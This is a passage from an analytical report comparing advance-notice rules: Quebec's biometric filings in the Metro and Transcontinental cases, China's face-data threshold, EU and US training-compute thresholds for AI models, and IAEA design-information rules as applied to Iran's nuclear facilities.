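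By then, almost 22 months had passed since the notice without a launch. The delay is a success for people who object to face scanning in shops, but a serious cost for a retailer that believes it is losing millions to repeat thieves. The formal requirement of only 60 days' notice gave the retailer little reason to expect such a long delay.

### A system already on the door

In the Transcontinental case, the same duty applied after the company had already installed the equipment. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company fitted a face reader at its plant in Beauceville so that staff could enter without touching anything. The device also took their temperature. Employees signed a consent form and were photographed, and the system converted each photograph into a code. When the device recognised an employee, the door unlocked for two seconds.

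According to the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec, the company stated on its form that it had created the bank on 1 September 2020 and would start using it on 23 September. The form arrived on 2 October, a month after the bank's creation and nine days after the date given for its first use. The notice was therefore late even under the older rule, which applied before the 60-day period existed.

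The Commission received further answers in February, March and September 2021. The next exchange recorded in its decision was in June 2023, when the company reported that it had stopped taking temperatures in October 2022 and had destroyed the readings. The Commission sent its warning on 20 June 2024 and received no reply. On 4 September 2024, it gave the company 90 days to stop using face recognition and destroy the templates. That was 1,433 days after the notice, and the decision records no request to suspend the system in the meantime.

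Unlike Metro, Transcontinental had signed consent from each person. But it did not meet the necessity requirement, which consent cannot replace under Quebec law. The company cited a voluntary American customs-security programme, but the programme's guidance suggested badges, key cards and codes as well as biometrics. It said employees might lend or copy cards, but gave no example of anyone doing so. It also noted that the photographs were encrypted, and the Commission answered that encryption makes a leak less likely but does not make the collection less intrusive.

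| | Metro | Transcontinental |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | Every customer in the participating shops | Employees at one plant |
| State of the system at notice | Planned | Created and, by the date on the form, in service |
| Express consent | None planned | Signed forms |
| Necessity | Shown, with conditions | Not shown |
| From notice to first order | 165 days | 1,433 days |
| Order | Do not launch | Stop and destroy within 90 days |

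The timing of the notices does not explain the whole difference between the two cases. Metro's plan affected the general public and raised a point of law that the Commission could settle without much evidence. Transcontinental's affected one workforce, began in a pandemic and changed along the way. But the delay meant that Transcontinental's employees kept having their faces scanned at the door while the Commission considered the system, whereas Metro's pilot scanned nobody during its review. An order to destroy Transcontinental's templates could not undo those years of use.

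Like private companies, some US government agencies have given late notice, announcing databases only after they had begun using them. Transcontinental's late notice had no visible consequence, because the order rests entirely on the lack of necessity.

### A hundred notices a year

The Commission received 104 biometric disclosures in the year to 31 March 2025, according to its annual report. Private organisations sent 99 and public bodies sent five. The total had risen by 206% in three years, which implies about 34 at the start. The Commission "processed" 100 disclosures during the year.

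That figure shows that the office was roughly keeping up with incoming files. It does not show that officials approved 100 systems, or how closely they examined them. Some of the 100 may not be among that year's 104, since a file opened in one year may be processed in the next. The Commission publishes an average handling time for complaints, but its passage on biometrics gives neither a handling time nor a breakdown of results. A file that an official closed after a brief look therefore counts the same as one that led a company to redesign its system.

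The oversight section issued a total of four decisions and warnings on all subjects that year. Metro and Transcontinental each received one warning and one decision in the same period. If the Commission counts warnings and decisions separately, these two cases account for all four, and no other builder of a biometric system received a formal warning or a decision that year.

The section that handled the biometric notices also received 549 complaints, 514 reports of privacy incidents and 936 agreements on sharing personal information. Biometric notices made up about one in twenty of these incoming files. The Commission had 102 staff for all its work, including a tribunal that hears disputes over access to documents. The biometric notices were still few enough to read, which was hardly true of notices under the general duty to notify data processing that the European Union abolished in 2018.

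The law firm Osler's *High bar for biometric data processing* says that Quebec's unusual filing requirements have empowered the Commission to act against companies that use biometric tools. Both cases here support that view, because each began with a form the company itself had filed. But enforcement has been rare. *La CAI du Québec ordonne à l'entreprise de cesser la collecte* (2025), by the law firm Torys, counts the Transcontinental order as only the Commission's tenth decision on biometrics since 2000.

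An office may issue few orders for several reasons. Officials may settle most problems by telephone, in which case formal orders would be a poor measure of their work. Some companies may drop doubtful plans when they see the questions on consent and alternatives, and those projects are never counted. Or officials may file most notices without acting on them. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know how many builders changed or withdrew a plan after giving notice, and how long they waited for a first substantive reply.

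In the abridged version of its five-year review, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the Commission d'accès à l'information itself argues that procedural duties to document, inform and assess can burden harmless practices while letting risky ones continue as long as the paperwork is in order. It suggests considering explicit bans on some practices and earlier controls on technologies, and looks to product-safety law as a model.

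For biometrics, its firm proposal is more modest. Recommendation 58 would move the rules in sections 44 to 45 from the information-technology law to Quebec's general privacy laws, for coherence and clarity. A company that consults only those laws would then be less likely to miss the rules. The recommendation does not include a longer lead time, a standstill during investigations or a deadline for the Commission to reply, so by itself it would not have shortened the Transcontinental case or made Metro's pause compulsory.

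### China's count of faces

China's filing requirement depends on both what a database stores and how many people it covers. Under the Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, in force since June 2025, an organisation must file with the authorities within 30 working days of reaching 100,000 people in its stored face data. A company that adds 500 people a day would reach the threshold after 200 days and could file about six weeks later, after roughly eight months of collecting faces.

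The filing therefore cannot prevent the database from being created. It does tell the authorities where the large collections are, which matters because a leak of face data does more damage when it covers more people, and victims cannot change their faces. The Chinese threshold also spares small organisations the paperwork. A workshop with a face-recognition lock would have to notify in Quebec but would fall far below the threshold in China.

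The number of stored faces is a poor measure of intrusion, though. Metro's database would have held pictures only of suspects, and the company promised to discard everyone else's templates. It could have scanned a million customers against a list of 2,000 people, and the count would still have been 2,000. Quebec's rule brought the plan to the regulator before the first scan because the law applies according to what the system does to the people who walk past it, whereas China's rule would have applied only if the list of suspects had been fifty times longer.

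## AI training runs: triggers set by computing power

Before an AI company trains a large language model, it cannot predict with much confidence what the model will be able to do. A trigger based on function, like Quebec's, could leave the company unsure whether it owed notice until the model existed. Officials also could not easily list dangerous models that nobody has built yet. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States instead chose training compute, the number of operations that training takes, which a company can work out from its plans.

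### Why lawmakers count operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It learns from tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Training compute rises with the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using a compute threshold, since it can replace separate limits on model size and training data. The guidelines also call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

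Compute is a practical trigger for early notice because a company can estimate it from a plan, whereas nobody can test what a model does until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders can check the figure without seeing a company's secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold exempts most small developers.

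A compute trigger is useful only if compute is related to capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce results for 231 language models, in which larger training runs were clearly associated with better prediction of the next token. Compute is less closely linked to danger. It gives some guide to a model's average performance across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task, which is what matters to an official worried about cyberattacks or pathogens.

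### Two ways to count

The quicker method starts from the model's design. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For most large language models this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

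A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is nearly four times above it:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published computing-power figures for two of its Llama 3 models in 2024. One model was above the threshold and the other was below it.

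In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters, called active parameters, process each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission offers the short formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which means counting only the active parameters.

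The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the combined speed is:

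16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

At that speed, the 16,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. Training the 405-billion-parameter model would take them about 69 days. Builders plan runs of this size in advance, so they know before training starts that they will cross the threshold, and roughly in which week.

Reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, this costs about $14 million, which is more than most university laboratories can afford, though a well-funded start-up could.

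A builder may use either method, or another one, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A builder that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it, and still be within the permitted error. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast on less precise numbers, so the same 16,000 chips might cross the threshold in nine days instead of 18.

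Erben and colleagues recommend requiring builders to report estimates by both methods, because a false figure is harder to keep consistent across the two. If the builder of the 405-billion-parameter model said it had trained for only 30 days on those 16,000 chips, the chips would have had to run at 92% of their peak, more than twice the utilisation assumed above. The guidelines require only one estimate. According to a summary of an open letter to EU leaders in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the signatories want the EU to become able to check claims about compute for itself.

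### What goes into the total

Pre-training, the main training run, teaches a model from a large body of general data. Companies then usually fine-tune the model, training it further for particular tasks or behaviour. They may also train it on synthetic data, which is written by another model. A recital in the AI Act, an explanatory passage before the articles, includes all three activities in the total training compute. As a general rule, the European Commission says builders should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

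Suppose a company builds a model with 100 billion parameters and trains it partly on text generated by a larger model. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for training.

| Activity | FLOP | Counts toward the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of private training text with a parent model of 400 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
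| Fine-tuning | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the parent model | 38 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Experiments that taught the staff something but left nothing in the model | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company must give notice. If it had made the synthetic text publicly accessible, it could have left out the compute used to generate it, and the total would have been 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a builder may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

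Leaving out the parent model's training is the most generous exclusion. The new model may owe much of its ability to the parent, but its total includes none of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent. One reason for the exclusion is that the parent is already above the threshold, and counting its training again for every small model derived from it would bring many weak models under the rule. Erben and colleagues warn, however, that any definition of the total can encourage designs that obey the rule but defeat its purpose.

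Computing power used after release also counts toward the threshold, because the Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one life cycle. A company that releases a model at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 6 × 10²³ to improve it will cross the threshold when the model is already in use.

### When a builder "knows"

The AI Act's classification rule, published by the European Commission as *Article 51*, places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, but it does not define the class by compute.

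The presumption covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only forecast the weather could be trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without its builder having to notify the Commission.

The two-week deadline in Article 52 can start before a model crosses the threshold, if "it becomes known that it will be met". That phrase could require certainty or only a good guess. The Commission's guidelines adopt a reading close to the second, under which it is enough that the builder can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. Builders should therefore estimate the total computing power before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify; otherwise, they must keep tracking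 the total. The guidelines do not bind builders, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The two-week deadline starts when the builder has the relevant knowledge, so it can fall at very different points in a project. In these examples, training starts on 20 March 2027 at 40% utilisation.

| Builder | Completes its estimate | Notice due by | Crosses 10²⁵ FLOP |
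|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 chips, early estimate | 1 March | 15 March, before training starts | 7 April |
| 16,000 chips, late estimate | 19 March | 2 April, 13 days into training | 7 April |
| 100,000 chips, late estimate | 19 March | 2 April, 13 days into training | 22 March |

The largest builder could therefore file eleven days after crossing the threshold and still meet the two-week limit. The Act also requires notice "without delay", and a company with 100,000 chips would struggle to explain why it made its first estimate only the day before training. Even so, among builders that file near the end of the two weeks, those with the most hardware give the Commission the least warning before they cross the threshold.

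Erben and colleagues suggest that developers usually have enough certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts. A builder that took its full two weeks to file would then do so between a week before the start and a week after it. They recommend an earlier first notice, when the company settles its allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before training. That notice could therefore fall due before the builder has the certainty they describe, and they acknowledge that it may contain little information about risk because no trained model exists yet. More detailed filings would follow once training ends and once the model is final.

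The Commission's form of notice requires little information. It must contain the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the builder arrived at it. The company in the synthetic-text example would report 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which appears to equal the threshold exactly. Unlike Quebec's biometric form, the notice need not include facts that would show whether the project breaks other rules.

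A builder that contests the classification has to supply more information, which should include actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The builder must prove its case and cannot rely on safety measures to do so, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that still exists. Filing an objection does not suspend the builder's duties. If the Commission accepts the objection and the facts later change substantially, the builder must notify it again.

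The Commission can also designate models below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But it appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, ten months after the duty to notify began to apply. If the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities, the builder can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

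### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies modify models that other companies have trained. The European Commission treats a modifier as the new provider, the Act's word for the builder, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Otherwise, a shop that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own catalogue would owe the same duties as the company that built the chatbot. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

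For the model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the modifier would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the limit. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model already in the systemic-risk class, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP limit above. Anyone modifying a very large model therefore has a reason to ask how much compute went into it.

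Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model using more computing power than the limit must notify the Commission separately. According to the Commission, few modifications in 2025 used that much.

The fraction leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold, but the second company has added less than a third, so it does not ordinarily become the provider, and the first company did not make the change. Under the guidelines' indicators, neither would owe a notice, although the Commission could still designate the model.

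### The thresholds in the 2023 American order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed the government to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models. The reports had to cover both planned and ongoing training. The computing threshold was much lower for biology models than for general ones. A separate trigger applied to owners of large computing clusters, regardless of what they planned to train.

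| Trigger | Threshold |
|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model presumed to have high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| US order: any AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| US order: model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations |
| US order: computing cluster in one data centre, with fast internal connections | Theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second |

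The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences are usually far smaller than language models, so a single threshold set for chatbots would miss nearly all of them. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the American biological threshold and a tenth of the European one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. It is harder to show that a protein model is "general-purpose" at all, because the Commission's rough test is based on language, images or video.

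Unlike the other triggers, the cluster trigger measured a rate. A peak of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ each. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Reports under this trigger showed the government who could train a very large model quickly, just as a declaration of a chemical plant reveals capacity as well as output. The model trigger was still needed because slower clusters can also reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example have less than a fifth of the reportable speed but would reach that total in about six months.

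### The dispute over the proxy

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, published the best-known criticism of these rules, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper Cohere published the same year, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells models, so it had a commercial interest in lighter rules. But part of the criticism soon looked right when DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading American models after using a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU presumption.

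In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which has the same main title as the 2025 study, Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defended it as an initial filter. They argued that a threshold should determine which models warrant notification and closer scrutiny, and that tests of those models should then help determine what safety measures the builder must take.

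Hooker's objection is strong against any rule that treats a model as dangerous above a compute threshold and safe below it. It is weaker against a duty to send a short form, because a false alarm then places little burden on the builder or the authority. The AI Act falls between these cases. A builder whose model crosses the threshold must not only notify the authority but also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even while contesting the classification. The Act therefore attaches more consequences to compute than Heim and Koessler's filter does, although the right to object lessens this effect.

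The 10²⁵ threshold may also matter more in practice than a rebuttable presumption should. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that it would, because the rest of Article 51 offers no definite cutoff. It is much easier for a company's lawyer to compare a computing estimate with 10²⁵ than to decide whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, particularly before the model exists.

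By 2025 even supporters of the proxy saw it getting worse. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, partly because companies were gaining more from techniques applied after the main training run. They still considered compute the best measure available before deployment, but proposed using it more narrowly, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time instead of tracking a fixed level of capability.

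Test scores are an alternative to a compute threshold. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from varied benchmarks, or standard tests, into a simple measure of capability. Article 51 is concerned with capability, so this measure fits it more closely than compute does, and it would catch a capable model trained with little compute. But a model has no scores before training. A builder can forecast them from smaller models, and the Commission invites such forecasts from builders that object to a classification. However, a forecast is easier to dispute than a count of chips and days. Benchmarks therefore seem better suited to correcting the compute threshold after training than to deciding who must give notice before it.

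### A threshold under review

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. Better methods let builders reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because spending on compute keeps rising and more models exceed a threshold meant for the most advanced. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, a pace equivalent to tenfold growth in about a year and a half.

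Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led EU policymakers to consider a change, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

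In October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to a change. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

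The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments. The scientific panel met in November 2026 and discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. The threshold does not appear in the Commission's account of the meeting.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two of them with more than 10²⁶. Extending past trends, it forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (range 45 to 148). Not every model counted would fall under the Act. Still, even the low end of the forecast for 10²⁶ is more than twice the upper limit of 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind. A one-time tenfold increase in the threshold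 would therefore reduce the caseload for a few years at most.

Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the size of the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run. A threshold tied to the largest run would keep the number of covered models small but make planning harder. A builder might begin a long project above the threshold and finish below it, and could not calculate the threshold if a competitor kept the largest run secret. A published number with scheduled reviews seems the better choice, because builders must be able to check in advance whether the duty applies.

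A higher threshold would also give the Commission less information. At 10²⁶, the builder of the 405-billion-parameter model would no longer have to submit a notice, although it could easily have written one. Under the Act, the same condition triggers both the notice and the heavier safety duties, so the Commission cannot raise the threshold to relieve smaller builders of those duties and still receive their notices.

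## Nuclear facilities: when notice falls due

States have had to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of new nuclear facilities for about fifty years, but the deadline has changed. The original rule normally required a state to describe a facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. Since 1992, the agency has asked states to give notice as soon as they decide to build. Both rules are known as Code 3.1, after their place in the agency's standard arrangements with states. Iran has twice accepted the newer rule and then abandoned it, and its nuclear programme shows what a state can do under each deadline.

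### What inspectors do with a design

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In these checks, called safeguards, inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium a facility reports with what they can measure, to see whether any is missing. To do this, they need to know where material enters the building, where it can accumulate and how it could leave.

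Design information covers a facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator measures and records that material. The agency checks this information in two steps. In a design information examination, inspectors study the documents, which they can do off site. In a design information verification, they visit the site and compare the building with the documents.

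The agency then decides where to take measurements and where to install cameras and seals. If a drawing shows that enriched uranium leaves a plant through one pipe, inspectors can measure the flow there, but they will miss any uranium that leaves through a second pipe. Inspectors can easily find a second pipe during construction, but once workers have covered it with concrete, they may have to rely on the operator's word that there isn't one.

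The preparations also have to be complete before the material arrives. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%, while the fuel in Iran's power reactor at Bushehr is at 4.5%.

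A plant's design can change after it opens. In early 2023 the IAEA complained that Iran had substantially changed how it produced highly enriched uranium at Fordow, its underground plant near Qom, without telling the agency in advance. According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, the agency told member states that this undermined its ability to adjust its safeguards there. The agency responded by inspecting more often and more intensively. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the agency's report "incorrect". More frequent inspections can partly make up for missing notice, but only while the state lets inspectors in.

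### The original code and the modified code

After the first notice, the modified code requires the state to send fuller information as the design develops, through construction and up to the facility's first tests. The IAEA's 2017 model text adds two 180-day deadlines for completed questionnaires.

Suppose a state decides on 1 March 2027 to build an enrichment plant, starts construction two years later and plans to bring in the first uranium on 1 March 2034.

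| Date | Event | Notice due under the original code | Notice due under the modified code, with the model text's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Decision to build | None | Preliminary design information |
| 2 September 2028 | 180 days before construction | None | Completed questionnaire |
| 1 March 2029 | Construction starts | None | Updates as the design develops |
| 2 September 2033 | 180 days before first uranium | Design information | Questionnaire on the plant as built |

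Under the original code, the IAEA might not learn of the plant until six and a half years after the decision, when 90% of the construction period had passed. Even that deadline was flexible, because it applied only "normally" and was counted back from the date when the facility was "scheduled" to receive material, which the builder sets.

The agency changed the rule because of what inspectors discovered in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors had been visiting its declared facilities for years, but it had been secretly building plants to enrich uranium. One at Tarmiya had begun to operate, and another at Ash Sharqat was still under construction. Iraq had broken the existing rules by processing uranium without reporting it, but the original code did not require notice of an unfinished plant until 180 days before it was due to receive uranium. In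 February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of states that oversees the agency, called on states to provide design information when they decided to build a plant.

An earlier deadline would probably not have made Iraq's government admit to a weapons programme. But under the original code, a state caught with a half-built enrichment plant could say it had planned to give notice later. The modified code removes that excuse by making the unreported plant a breach even if it has never held uranium.

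In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor under construction, which Syria denied. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations for building the reactor without declaring it and for failing to provide design information. The Board did not need to show that the reactor had ever contained fuel.

### Iran's acceptance and its first withdrawal

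The 1992 decision bound a state only once that state agreed to change its subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany its safeguards agreement. Iran did not agree for more than ten years. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had not yet received uranium, so under the original code Iran could say its notice was not due. In February 2003, after the agency's director visited the site, Iran accepted the modified code in an exchange of letters.

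On 29 March 2007, five days after the United Nations Security Council tightened sanctions on it, Iran told the agency that it was suspending its acceptance of the modified code and returning to the 1976 version. It argued that the older text still applied because its parliament had never ratified the change.

The agency replied that Iran could not suspend the modified code alone. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both parties agree, and the agreement contains no procedure for suspending them. Article 39 also allows such changes without amending the agreement itself, which weakens the argument that parliament had to approve this one. Iran's own conduct also weakens that argument, since it had treated the modified code as binding for four years without ratification.

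The agency has the stronger argument, both on the text and on the practical consequences. If a state could return to the later deadline whenever it liked, it would be most likely to do so when it had decided to build something it wanted to hide. The early deadline would then apply only to projects the state was willing to disclose anyway.

The seriousness of the breach is less clear. The safeguards agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the subsidiary arrangements set the exact date. In 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's position was inconsistent with those arrangements. But the adviser found it difficult to conclude that meeting the original deadline breached the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had long accepted that deadline as sufficient. By February 2026, however, the IAEA was describing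 Iran's failure to apply the modified code as contrary to the agreement and to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board.

### Fordow and the date of a decision

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site, known as Fordow. Inspectors visited in October and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but none had been installed.

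Iran said that the plant would start operating in 2011. Even if the plant had started on 1 January of that year, the original code would not have required notice until July 2010. By Iran's reading of the law, the letter was at least nine months early. Under the modified code, it was about two years late, even by Iran's account of when the project began.

The IAEA had reason to doubt Iran's account. Iran said that the site was first intended for another use, and that its atomic energy organisation received it in the second half of 2007 and began work on the enrichment plant then. Satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments also told the IAEA that design work on the plant had started in 2006.

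The difference of a year mattered because Iran had withdrawn from the modified code in March 2007. If it decided to build the plant later that year, it could rely on its argument about ratification, but if it decided in 2006, it had failed to give notice while it still accepted that the modified code applied. The satellite images of people digging into a mountain couldn't settle when Iran made the decision, because a tunnel for an enrichment plant may look much like one for storage or shelter until somebody installs the equipment.

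### Darkhovin, a reactor announced in public

Iran resumed applying the modified code in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the code again on 23 February 2021, after its parliament ordered the government to end the deal's voluntary measures. Iran counted the code as one of them. The IAEA has answered that the obligation to apply the code dates from 2003 and never depended on the deal.

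This time the dispute involved projects that Iran had publicly announced. In June 2023 its atomic energy organisation said on its website that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November, the organisation's head said that excavation for the main building of a reactor called the IR-360 would begin "in the coming days". Iranian officials have long used that name for a power reactor planned at Darkhovin, in south-west Iran. The IAEA discussed these statements in a report in early 2024 and again reminded Iran that it could not suspend the code unilaterally.

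Under the original code, Iran would not have to give notice of such a reactor until 180 days before its first fuel arrived, which could be years after excavation, whereas the modified code required notice before excavation began. By February 2026, Iran had declared the Karun power plant at Darkhovin, which was in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material. But the IAEA reported that it had received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran had announced.

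A power reactor that officials advertise on a website is less worrying than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The agency knew that the reactors were coming and roughly where, but it didn't have the layout, which it needs to plan its measurements and to visit while the walls are still open. A public announcement therefore gives the agency only part of the information it needs from a notice.

### Isfahan, declared the day before the bombing

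On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to examine the design and visit the plant immediately, and Iran agreed. The inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the agency cancelled the visit.

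The agency learned very little from the notice. In February 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was operating or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran said the plant had come under military attack but did not say what had been inside. On 6 February the agency asked Iran to arrange the cancelled examination and visit. On 18 February it offered to study the plans in Tehran if inspectors could not go to the site. When the agency issued its report on 27 February, 260 days after the declaration, nobody from the agency had seen the plant.

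The original code does not fully protect Iran. It would have allowed uranium into the plant from 9 December 2025 if the declaration of 12 June had contained proper design information. But both versions of the code require the design itself, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency had still not seen any plans in November 2026. If the plant has received uranium, or is due to receive it within 180 days, Iran has missed the later deadline as well as the earlier one. The agency cannot tell whether either is the case without access to the plant.

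The plant matters more because of the uranium that may be near it. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats told Reuters they thought the new plant was in the same tunnels, although a senior diplomat said the plant's location remained unknown.

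### The dispute in 2026

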